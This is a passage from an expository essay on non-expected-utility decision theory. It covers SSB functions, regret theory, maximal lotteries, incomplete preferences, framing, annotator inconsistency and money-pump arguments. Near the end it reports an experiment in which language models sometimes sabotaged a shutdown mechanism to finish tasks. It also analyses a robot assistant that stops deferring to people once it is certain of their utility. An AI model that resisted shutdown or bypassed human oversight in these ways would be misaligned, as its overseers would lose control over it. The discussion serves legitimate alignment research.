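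Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, show why a condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose there are two outcomes, and a person prefers p to q only if p gives the first outcome a chance above two thirds and q gives it a chance below one third. This person is indifferent between chances of 90 and 50 per cent, and between 50 and 10 per cent, but prefers 90 to 10. This preference relation is continuous and respects mixtures, but no SSB function represents it.

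Part of independence survives. By bilinearity,

φ(p, αp + (1−α)q) = (1−α)φ(p, q),

so if p ties with q, it also ties with every mixture of the two. This is the betweenness axiom, which weighted utility also satisfies. In fact, Brandl and Brandt note that adding transitivity to Fishburn's conditions yields weighted utility, and that adding independence as well yields expected utility.

The earlier example of weighted utility shows how an SSB function can produce the common ratio effect without any cycle. That person had utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for nothing, 3,000 and 4,000, and gave "nothing" double weight. Their margins are g(x)g(y)[u(x) − u(y)], where g is the weight. So 3,000 beats nothing by 1.4, 4,000 beats nothing by 2, and 4,000 beats 3,000 by 0.3. For the common ratio gambles,

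φ(A, B) = 0.80 × (−0.3) + 0.20 × 1.4 = 0.04,

φ(C, D) = 0.05 × (−0.3) + 0.20 × 1.4 − 0.15 × 2 = −0.035.

As before, the person prefers A to B, but D to C.

### Regret as a source of margins

In the example, 4,000 beats 0 by 2, more than the two smaller steps combined (1.4 + 0.3). Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, offers a psychological reason for such a pattern. David Bell developed a similar idea in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, which suggests that expected utility may appear to fail because people care about more than money. They may regret a choice if they learn that another option would have paid more, and they may be willing to give up some money to avoid that regret.

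Loomes and Sugden let the value of receiving x depend on the outcome y that the person gave up:

M(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)).

Here c(x) is how good x would be if it simply arrived without any choice, and R is the regret or rejoicing that comes from the comparison. Suppose that in some event, option p pays x and option q pays y. Choosing p gives M(x, y) and choosing q gives M(y, x), so the advantage of p in that event is

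φ(x, y) = M(x, y) − M(y, x).

This function is skew-symmetric by construction. If R is zero, it reduces to c(x) − c(y), and the person maximises expected utility. If large regrets hurt disproportionately, a large gap between outcomes counts for more than the sum of the smaller gaps that make it up.

But regret depends on what the other option would have paid in the same event, and lotteries leave that out. Suppose three tickets pay according to the colour of a ball, with each colour equally likely:

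| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Q | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| R | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Suppose a gap of $10 has a margin of 1 and a gap of $20 has a margin of 3. Against Q, ticket P loses by 1 on both red and white but wins by 3 on blue, so the person prefers P. By the same calculation, they prefer Q to R and R to P. Yet all three tickets are the same lottery, an equal chance of $10, $20 or $30. If each ticket paid according to its own separate draw, the margins would cancel and the person would be indifferent.

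Regret theory defines a preference relation on lotteries only if we treat their outcomes as independent, in which case it coincides with SSB theory. Independence is a reasonable assumption for two gambles decided by separate draws, but not for two insurance policies against the same storm.

Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, compare gambles state by state. In their model, a person prefers gamble f to gamble g if the margin φ(f(s), g(s)), averaged over all states of the world s, is positive. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives a similar rule, with the person's own probabilities for the states, by weakening the ordering axiom in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility.

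Choosing among more than two options raises a further problem, because a person who takes one option gives up several others. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend their theory to such choices, including cases where the person's preferences over pairs form a cycle.

The evidence for regret as an explanation of choices is mixed. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) reports an experiment in which most people were averse to regret but did not have the attitudes to risk that regret theory predicts. Baillon and colleagues' tailored gambles, described in the previous section, also produced few of the cycles the theory predicts. An SSB function can describe a cycle among sure outcomes whether or not regret causes it.

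An SSB function can also produce cycles when a person's ranking of sure outcomes has no cycles. If every margin is 1, however far apart the two prizes are, the person prefers the lottery more likely to give the better prize, which leads to the Steinhaus–Trybula cycles of the previous section. Brandl and Brandt cite Butler and Pogrebna's experiment as support for preferences of this kind, although in the set of gambles that produced the most cycles, most ran in the opposite direction to the one this rule predicts.

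### A cycle with margins 1, 2 and 3

Suppose a person is choosing between three restaurants, and

φ(a, b) = 1, φ(b, c) = 2, φ(c, a) = 3.

They prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so for each restaurant there is another that they prefer. Now let them use a lottery m that gives a, b and c with probabilities x, y and z. By bilinearity, its margins over the three restaurants are

φ(m, a) = 3z − y,

φ(m, b) = x − 2z,

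φ(m, c) = 2y − 3x.

We want all three to be zero or more. If they are, no other lottery beats m, because the margin of m over any lottery is an average of these three. The conditions are y ≤ 3z, 2z ≤ x and 3x ≤ 2y, which we can put in a chain:

3x ≤ 2y ≤ 6z ≤ 3x.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. This means x = 2z and y = 3z. The probabilities add up to 1, so z = 1/6. The only lottery that nothing beats gives a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6.

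Each restaurant's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For instance, b gets 3/6 because c beats a by 3. Although c has the biggest win, it gets the lowest probability. It wins big only against a, so a lottery containing a needs a high probability of b, which beats c, to offset c's advantage.

The person would rather have b for certain than an even lottery over the three restaurants, because the lottery's margin over b is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. A modeller who recorded only the direction of each preference would have treated all three margins as equal and so recommended the even lottery.

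To measure the margins, an experimenter has to ask about lotteries. This person is indifferent between a for certain and a lottery that gives b with probability 3/4 and c otherwise. Since 3/4 × 1 = 1/4 × 3, the experimenter can infer that c beats a by three times as much as a beats b. The person is also indifferent between b and a 2/3 chance of a with c otherwise, so b beats c by twice as much as a beats b. These two answers fix all the margins up to scale, and therefore a third answer: the person must be indifferent between c and a 2/5 chance of a with b otherwise. If they give a clearly different answer, no SSB function fits them, so the third question is a test of the symmetry axiom.

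In the probability triangle, the indifference curves are straight lines under all of these theories. Under expected utility, the lines are parallel. When weighted utility breaks independence, the lines all meet, when extended, at one point outside the triangle. With a cycle, they meet inside the triangle, at m, and the preferences run in a circle around that point.

### Why such a lottery always exists

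A lottery is maximal if the person strictly prefers no other available lottery to it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, to Fishburn in 1984. Both applied it to elections, where the margin of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x minus the share who prefer y.

The proof that one exists turns the preferences into a game. Two players each name an outcome without seeing the other's choice. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x, y). If φ(x, y) is negative, the first pays the second. Both players may choose at random, so each strategy is a lottery.

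Let v be the highest average payment that the first player can guarantee, whatever the second does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to any such game with finitely many outcomes, and implies that v is also the lowest average to which the second player can hold the first. Skew-symmetry makes the game look the same from both sides, so the highest average the second player can guarantee is also v. One player's gain is the other's loss, so this lowest average is −v. Hence v = −v, so v = 0. The first player therefore has a lottery p with φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, and this p is a maximal lottery.

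A computer can find this gamble by linear programming, even for large sets of outcomes. The unknowns are the probabilities p(x), which must add up to 1 and satisfy Σ p(x)φ(x, y) ≥ 0 for each outcome y. Some methods for training language models are designed to solve the same kind of game.

The person needs to randomise only if every outcome loses to another outcome. If a sure outcome ties with or beats each of the others, then by bilinearity it also ties with or beats every lottery, so it is maximal. If it beats each of the other outcomes, it is the only maximal lottery.

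In 1971 the economist Hugo Sonnenschein proved a more general result that does not need φ. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) states its two conditions. The first, a form of continuity, is that if p is better than q, p is also better than every lottery close enough to q. The second, a form of convexity, is that if q and r are both better than p, so is every mixture of them. When both hold, the person has a maximal lottery in every non-empty, closed set of lotteries that contains all mixtures of its members.

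The proof that a maximal lottery exists uses convexity where such proofs usually use transitivity. For each available lottery p, let N(p) be the set of lotteries that p does not beat. A maximal lottery is one that belongs to all these sets. Take any finite list of lotteries and any mixture s of them. If every lottery on the list were better than s, convexity would make s better than itself, which is impossible. So at least one lottery p on the list does not beat s, which means s belongs to N(p). The sets are closed by continuity, so the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, a standard result in topology, guarantees that they have a point in common, and that point is a maximal lottery.

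Brandl and Brandt prove that choosing maximal lotteries in this way is consistent across menus in two respects. If the person chooses a lottery from a menu, they also choose it from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. If they choose a lottery from each of two menus, they also choose it from the menu of all mixtures of the options in both. Conversely, under continuity, any method of choice with these two properties amounts to picking the maximal lotteries of some continuous and convex relation, which may or may not be transitive.

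### Randomising as an answer to a cycle

All this assumes that a lottery is an acceptable answer, but it is a strange answer for one person making one choice. Brandl and Brandt argue that a person who has picked their maximal lottery would not be tempted to exchange it for anything else on offer, but that is true only until the draw. If somebody who can't settle on a restaurant draws lots and gets c, they now have c for certain and still prefer b.

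Randomising makes more sense when the choice recurs. Brandl and colleagues give the example of coworkers choosing where to have lunch each day, and concede that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election. Over many lunches, m is more like a varied diet than a gamble, because the coworkers go to b about half the time, to a about a third of the time and to c about a sixth of the time.

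A mixture can also be a division of something instead of a gamble. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates must split a budget between education, transport, health and the military. There are four proposals, and majorities cycle over three of them: A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The maximal mixture puts weight 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B and 2/3 on C, and none on the fourth proposal. The resulting budget gives 25 per cent to education, 27 to transport, 30 to health and 18 to the military. But the calculation assumes that the delegates' preferences are linear in the shares, which rules out diminishing returns to spending on any one department.

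Being maximal is also a weak recommendation, because a maximal option may only tie with the alternatives. In the restaurant example, m is maximal, but its margin over each restaurant is exactly zero. Becker and colleagues show that such ties can lead to waste when several people share a set of objects. In their example, one of three people prefers b to a and a to c, and is indifferent between b and c. For this person, an even chance of b or c ties with every other lottery, so it is maximal. A market in which people buy chances of objects with equal budgets may give them that lottery. The other two people would be better off if this person took c for certain, and this person would not mind, but nothing in the market leads them to do so. In this example, every assignment of chances results in envy or this kind of waste.

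The ties also mean that if the person dislikes uncertainty even slightly, no option is maximal. Suppose the margins are as before, except for a small penalty for not knowing where they will eat, which grows smoothly with the uncertainty. The restaurants still form a cycle, so none of them is maximal. Each restaurant now beats m, because m only tied with it before. Any other risky lottery also loses to at least one restaurant. Before the penalty, the three restaurants' margins over that lottery averaged zero when weighted by their probabilities in m, so at least one restaurant tied with it or beat it. The penalty applies only to the risky lottery, so that restaurant now beats it.

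This doesn't contradict Sonnenschein's theorem, because the person's preferences are no longer convex. The person prefers each of a, b and c to m, even though m is a mixture of them. If the person slightly liked uncertainty instead, their preferences would remain continuous and convex, so some lottery would still be maximal.

Bilinearity is therefore a substantive assumption about risk. It implies betweenness, so experimental evidence against betweenness is also evidence against bilinearity. Participants in McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 experiment liked mixtures, which does not threaten the existence of a maximal lottery, although the lottery calculated from the margins may no longer be maximal. But they were choosing between sums of money, and might feel differently about drawing lots for a flat or a medical treatment. If they dislike drawing lots and their preferences also form a cycle,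 they will prefer something else on the menu to whatever they choose.

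## Missing answers, and answers that depend on the question

Fishburn's function gives every pair of lotteries a number, so it has to use zero both for people who find the lotteries equally good and for people who have no view. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was a suitable idealisation, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, found the axiom hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. A person may instead answer every question clearly but give answers that change with the wording, which is also a problem for the modeller.

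### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose someone can't decide between a job as a teacher, x, and a job as a nurse, y. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to find out whether the person thinks the jobs are equally good. Suppose the person prefers x⁺, the same teaching job with $100 a year more in salary, to x. If they thought x and y were equally good, they would also prefer x⁺ to y, because x⁺ ≻ x and x ∼ y together imply x⁺ ≻ y when preferences are transitive. If they still can't decide between x⁺ and y, they don't think x and y are equally good, and they have no ranking of the two.

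*A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) gives an example of the same kind from shopping. When two goods have the same price, Ann sometimes spends all her money on the first and sometimes all of it on the second. The price of the second good then rises by half. If her preferences are complete, her earlier choices show that she was indifferent, so she should now always buy the first good. If they are incomplete, she may keep buying the second, even though her money now buys less of it.

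The test can mislead if a person has trouble perceiving small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes someone with a single utility function who prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold σ. This person might also fail to prefer x⁺ to y. But two improvements to x are enough for this person to prefer it to y, provided they notice each one. Since x was within σ of y, the first improvement lifts it above y and the second lifts it more than σ above y. By contrast, someone torn between two ways of valuing the jobs may stay undecided through many improvements.

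Ordinary choice data can't distinguish being indifferent from being undecided, because a person who has to choose will pick something either way. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, mention that experimenters can instead let people state that they cannot compare the options, or see whether people will pay a small price to postpone the decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay. But somebody who expects to learn more about the jobs might pay too, so the delay must not bring new information.

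### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected that a theory without completeness would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, did so in a paper that a journal published in 2004. Their theorem says that a transitive preference relation satisfies independence and continuity if and only if there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

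p ⪰ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in 𝒰.

Continuity here means that if two sequences of lotteries converge, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in the second, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second. The theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes and for many infinite ones.

Take a set with two functions, u and v, which might represent a person's concern for interesting work and for job security.

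| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| x⁺ | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss between x and y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two utility functions rank x and y differently, so the person has no ranking of them. Both functions rank x⁺ above x, but they rank x⁺ and y differently, so the person cannot rank x⁺ against y either. If both utilities of x rise by the same amount, x becomes at least as good as y only when that amount reaches 1, which is ten times the improvement in the table. The person also cannot rank the coin toss against x or y.

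In the proof, independence means that whether p is better than q depends only on the change in probabilities from q to p. If that change is an improvement, it is an improvement from any starting gamble, and so is any smaller or larger change in the same proportions. By transitivity, two improvements combined make another improvement. The improving changes therefore form a convex cone, and by continuity the cone includes its boundary.

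For any change outside such a cone, there is a linear function that is negative for that change but never negative inside the cone. A linear function of changes in probability is defined by one number per outcome, so it is a utility function. 𝒰 is the set of all such functions that are never negative inside the cone. If p is not at least as good as q, the change from q to p lies outside the cone, so at least one function in 𝒰 ranks p below q. When preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space or all of it, and one function is enough.

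Adding the average of u and v to the set changes nothing, because if both functions rank p at least as high as q, so does their average. Dubra and colleagues prove that the set is otherwise essentially unique.

Aumann had kept a single utility function, requiring only that it give p a higher expected utility than q whenever p ≻ q. A higher expected utility therefore need not mean that the person prefers p. In the example, u + v is such a function. It gives x⁺ a utility of 1.2 and y a utility of 1, so a modeller who inferred preferences from it would wrongly conclude that the person prefers x⁺ to y. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) conceded that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

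### The same options, different answers

A frame is any feature of a question, such as its wording, that can vary without changing the lotteries on offer. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other chose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Both groups faced the same two lotteries, but 72 per cent of the first group took the certain option, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

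The method of asking can matter as much as the wording. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partly for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programmes, 48 per cent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the complete clean-up with its cost and named the cost at which the partial one would be equally good. Anyone who names less than $250,000 must prefer the complete clean-up, but only 12 per cent did so. The psychologists who ran the experiment had predicted this difference because they thought people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between options than when they name a cost that makes them equally good.

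The best-known effect of this kind involves gambles. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected poor experimental design and repeated the work in 1979 with real money and tighter controls, but the reversals remained. One of their pairs was:

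- Safer bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1.
- Riskier bet: an 11/36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

The expected values are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but would sell it for no less than $3.50 and the riskier one for no less than $5. If the prices are accurate, the person finds the riskier bet as good as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and finds $3.50 as good as the safer bet. They should therefore prefer the riskier bet, but they chose the safer one.

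One explanation is that their preferences are cyclic, as regret theory allows. Another is that people overprice the riskier bet. A price is an amount of money, so they start from the $16 prize and don't adjust far enough for the low chance of winning it. Offering people a choice between each bet and a sure $4 can distinguish these explanations. If someone takes the riskier bet over $4, and $4 over the safer bet, their choices form a cycle. If they take $4 over the riskier bet, they had overpriced it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman ran this test in 1990 and traced about two thirds of the reversals to overpricing of the riskier bet alone, and about a tenth to cyclic choices alone.

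Some economists instead blamed the payment rule for the reversals. In many experiments, the participant names a minimum selling price for a bet and sells it if a randomly drawn offer meets that price. An expected-utility maximiser should name their true price, but someone who violates independence may do better by naming a different one. The 1990 experiment avoided this problem by using only the order of the prices to decide which bet people played, and the reversals persisted. Random error can also produce some reversals, especially if people price bets less reliably than they choose between them.

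Cailloux and Destercke count these findings as evidence of incompleteness, because they define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes. By this definition, a person whose answer depends on the frame has no preference between the two bets. But such a person may feel sure of their answer each time, and within a single frame a small improvement to one option may settle every close choice. Their case differs from that of the person who cannot choose between teaching and nursing, even if a modeller records both as gaps.

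### Annotators who contradict themselves

Developers of language models rely on annotators, people who rate the models' answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these ratings do not reflect a real preference. The researchers studied two datasets, PRISM, in which people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is. They looked for similar prompts rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

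| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Median annotator's inconsistency rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figure is doubtful. A robustness check in the same paper applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs and gives a rate of 54.9 per cent. Some of the differences may also be reasonable, since the two answers were not identical in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs.

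Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 pairs of scores that the same person had given to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and one person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classify 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no view but gave a score anyway, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because they selected the pairs for being inconsistent, the sample does not show how often people contradict themselves. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement, as they counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference that would explain the scores.

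Researchers tested the effect of wording with three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that one researcher had judged equivalent. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The average scores of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so the wording may have shifted people's scores in the same direction. In the other two pairs, the averages differed by about one point or less, so the differences between a person's scores look more like noise or individual readings of the prompts. The prompts in one pair were also only loosely equivalent, as one asked which degrees a bank's executives commonly hold and the other asked where its chief executive studied.

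Inconsistency may also affect the overall verdict. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But inconsistency here means how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to a baseline for that person. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones could count as inconsistent, while someone who rates everything in a theme as very harmful would not. The measure itself could therefore produce part of the link between consistency and high harm scores.

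These are ratings of single texts, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons. A person who rates more generously on some days than on others may still rank two answers in the same order every time. Still, the repeated greetings suggest that some entries in a preference dataset do not reflect any preference, and a format that requires a score for every item leaves no way to record that.

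### Comparisons that hold in every frame

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to draw conclusions from choices that depend on the frame. Their relation ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the frame or the other options. If someone's preference between the two bets reverses between choosing and pricing, the relation ranks neither bet above the other, provided we treat "which would you price higher?" as another frame for the same choice. It would still rank the safer bet above a copy of that bet with a $3 prize if the person never picks the copy when both are available.

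This relation cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it put a above b, b above c and c above a, and the person had to choose one of the three. They couldn't choose b, because a is available, or c, because b is available, or a, because c is available, so they would have nothing left to choose. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, as long as the person could face a menu containing all its members.

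For example, the person in the previous section prefers restaurant a to b, b to c and c to a when choosing between two at a time. If they choose a when all three are available, then they have chosen a over c in one menu and c over a in another, so the relation contains no comparison between a and c. It still ranks a above b and b above c, so it is not transitive, even though it has no cycles. If the person chooses each restaurant from the full menu on some days, no comparisons remain.

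A multi-utility representation is always transitive, so it cannot describe the relation in this example. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a representation that requires only independence and that every lottery be at least as good as itself. The relation need not be transitive or continuous. This representation resembles an earlier model in which utility functions are divided into several groups, and p is at least as good as q if, in at least one group, every function gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

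If the person maximises expected utility within each frame, but with a utility function that depends on the frame, we get the ordinary multi-utility model again. Then p is above q exactly when p has higher expected utility under every frame's function. In the disease example, the relation would not rank the original two options, but it would still put saving 210 people for certain above saving 200 for certain.

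Because the relation requires agreement in every frame, adding a frame can only remove comparisons. Random error removes them too. Someone who firmly prefers x but picks y by mistake one time in twenty has a 64 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 choices, and one mistake is enough to remove the comparison. All the students in the Zurich experiment on Allais's gambles contradicted themselves at least once in 11 repetitions, so for close choices the relation might retain very little. The comparisons it kept would mostly be obvious without a model.

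An analyst can tolerate occasional slips by ignoring choices that a person makes rarely, but then has to pick a cut-off for how rare. Bernheim and Rangel would also let the analyst discard choices if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This recovers some comparisons, but only if the analyst can tell a misunderstanding from a different way of looking at the choice.

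### Losses that no chance of gain outweighs

Some people say that no gain would justify any risk of a particular loss, which violates the continuity axiom. Their preferences may be lexicographic, ranking options by one utility function and using another only to break ties. For example, someone who would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars may care first about the chance of survival and only then about money.

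Lexicographic preferences use several utility functions, as incomplete preferences do, but they rank every pair of options by the first function on which the two differ. The later functions seldom matter in practice. For example, someone who puts the risk of death first and money second would hardly ever consider money, because nearly every choice changes the risk of death slightly.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems need such preferences, which they call non-Archimedean, to obey shutdown instructions. They cite an experiment in which several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. If each task is worth at most 1 and disobeying would let the system finish k tasks, a utility bonus for obeying must exceed k to guarantee obedience. No finite bonus is enough when the number of tasks has no limit. An infinite bonus would make the system obey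 but would erase the differences in value between tasks, so the system could not choose among them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank actions by obedience first and by task value second.

This argument works only if there is no limit to what the system could gain by disobeying. If it can finish at most 1,000 tasks before its next inspection, a bonus of 1,001 is enough. If each task counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 100.

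With a finite bonus of 1,001, the system would accept an extra 0.05 per cent chance of disobeying in order to finish one more task. Strict priority forbids this trade, but it could also stop a system from doing ordinary tasks. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences.

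In their model, though, an action either obeys the instruction or does not, with no probabilities in between. If installing an update made the shutdown switch very slightly more reliable, a system with strict priority would install it no matter how much work it had to abandon. The argument also concerns what designers want from a machine, so it does not show that people's own preferences over gambles break continuity.

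### What an assistant should do with a gap

Benavoli and colleagues base their argument about incompleteness on a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices. The robot has a plan that may improve on the status quo. It can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then approves the plan or switches the robot off. If the person never errs, deferring does no harm. If the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain of their utility, deferring can only do harm, because the robot already knows whether to carry out the plan. An uncertain robot has to weigh the risk that the person errs against its own uncertainty about their utility.

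Now suppose the person values options by both u and v but has to choose between x and y. They choose by taking a weighted average of the two functions. The weight on u varies from one choice to the next, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They choose x whenever the weight exceeds one half, which happens about 84 per cent of the time. Replacing x with x⁺ raises this to 93 per cent.

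This is the random-preference model again, but a robot that assumes one fixed utility function will treat the choices of y as mistakes. If it is also certain that it knows this function, it will stop deferring to the person, even though the person has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that annotators should be able to say when they cannot compare two answers, and that AI systems should represent several utility functions.

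The danger arises only if the robot has the wrong model and is certain of it. An uncertain robot may still defer to a person who seems error-prone, and a robot that modelled the varying weight would not treat that person's choices as errors. Recording gaps does not fully solve the problem. Benavoli and colleagues find that if the person does make errors and the robot is certain of both utility functions, deferring is still worse than one of the alternatives. Their argument therefore supports letting people report gaps, but it does not show that every safe assistant must represent incomplete preferences.

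It also leaves open what the robot should do when the person has no ranking. Benavoli and colleagues say the robot remains undecided and takes no action, but in their model doing nothing means keeping the status quo, which is one of the two options. If the person has y and the plan would bring x⁺, the robot leaves them with y, but if they had started with x⁺, they would have kept x⁺. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point, even though the person's preferences are the same in both cases.

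Asking the person avoids this, but they may invent an answer on the spot that depends on how the assistant words the question. Averaging u and v always gives an answer, but it imposes a trade-off that the person has not made.

Tossing a coin between x and y is no worse than picking one of them, and it can be better than a third option. Suppose z has a utility of 0.4 on both functions. The person cannot rank z against x or y. If the assistant may choose any option as long as no other option is preferred to it, it could choose z. But a coin toss between x and y scores 0.5 on both functions, so the person prefers it to z. The assistant can avoid this mistake by choosing only options that are best under some weighted average of u and v. Whatever the weights, x or y scores at least 0.5, so z is never best.

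Benavoli and colleagues also consider a simpler rule, which allows any option that is best on at least one of the utility functions in the set. If z scored 0.6 on both functions, this rule would exclude it, because x is best on u and y is best on v. Adding the average of u and v to the set would make the rule allow z, even though the addition changes none of the person's preferences. The options the rule allows therefore depend on which of several equivalent sets the assistant stores.

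None of these rules determines a choice between x and y, so the assistant needs something beyond the preference relation, such as a default, a coin flip or another question. It also needs to remember its past choices. If it always accepts either of two unranked options, it may exchange x⁺ for y today and y for x tomorrow, leaving the person with a worse job than the one they started with.

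## Is a violation a mistake?

If an assistant trades job x⁺ for y and then y for x, the person ends up worse off, even though neither trade went against a preference. Defenders of the vNM axioms use losses like this to argue that anyone who breaks an axiom is making a mistake. If they are right, a designer should correct violations before a system acts on someone's preferences, but if not, the correction overrides what the person wants.

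A money-pump argument for an axiom has two premises. One is that a person who breaks the axiom will, in some possible series of choices, end up with less than they could have had for free. The other is that rational preferences would never lead to such a loss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson develops these arguments most fully in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), he argues for completeness first and then relies on it in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence.

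### A money pump for cycles

The person described earlier compares Tversky's gambles by their prizes unless the chances of winning differ by more than 3/24. They prefer gamble a (a 7/24 chance of $5.00) to d (10/24 of $4.25), d to e (11/24 of $4.00), and e to a.

Suppose they own a. A dealer offers them e for a and 5 cents, and they accept. The dealer then offers d for e and 5 cents, and finally a for d and 5 cents. They accept both times, so they own a again but have paid 15 cents. Ten rounds would cost $1.50, slightly more than gamble a's expected value of $1.46. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

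To conclude that the cycle is irrational, we need three premises:

1. A small enough fee does not reverse a strict preference.
2. The person follows their preferences at each offer.
3. Someone with rational preferences does not pay for what they could have kept for nothing.

Most objections concern the second premise. A person who knows the dealer's plan can work backwards from the last offer. If they held d, they would buy a, so accepting d would leave them with a and 15 cents poorer. They would rather pay 5 cents for e and stop there, so if turning down an offer ends the dealing, they buy e and refuse d. The dealer has not exploited them, because they prefer e at that price to the gamble they started with.

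Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this objection with a money pump that works on people who look ahead. The dealer announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing. Anyone who turns down all three gets *a* for free.

- The dealer first offers a for 5 cents.
- The next offer is d for nothing.
- The last offer is e for nothing.

At the last offer the person would take e, because they prefer it to a. Turning down d therefore means getting e, so they would take d, which they prefer to e. This means that turning down the first offer leads to d, and they prefer a to d even after paying 5 cents. So they accept the first offer and pay 5 cents for a, which they could have had for free by turning down all three offers.

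The person could still decide to refuse every offer. Gustafsson's reply relies on decision-tree separability, which holds that a rational choice depends only on what the person can still get, not on how they reached that point. At the last offer they can get e or a, and they prefer e. If they take a, they avoid the loss by acting against one of the preferences in the cycle, so refusing does not defend those preferences.

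An opponent of the argument against cyclic preferences can answer that the earlier offers give the person a reason to refuse the last one. The argument therefore depends on whether past events can be reasons for a present choice. The same question arises for the arguments for independence and completeness.

Gustafsson argues that preferences are defective if they would lead to a loss in a possible situation, whether or not it arises, so the argument does not depend on how common money pumps are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an economic argument that competition drives out traders who run money pumps, which would protect people with cyclic preferences. AI systems may be easier to exploit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues showing that money pumps can extract value from language models with intransitive preferences.

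These money pumps work only against cyclic preferences, but preferences can violate transitivity without being cyclic. Someone might prefer a to b and b to c but have no ranking of a and c. This is one reason Gustafsson needs completeness before he can defend transitivity in full.

### A plan that the chooser abandons

In the common ratio gambles, many people prefer a sure 3,000 (A) to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 (B), but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 (D) to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 (C). Suppose a woman with these preferences faces the choice in two stages. She first has a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, she chooses between A and B.

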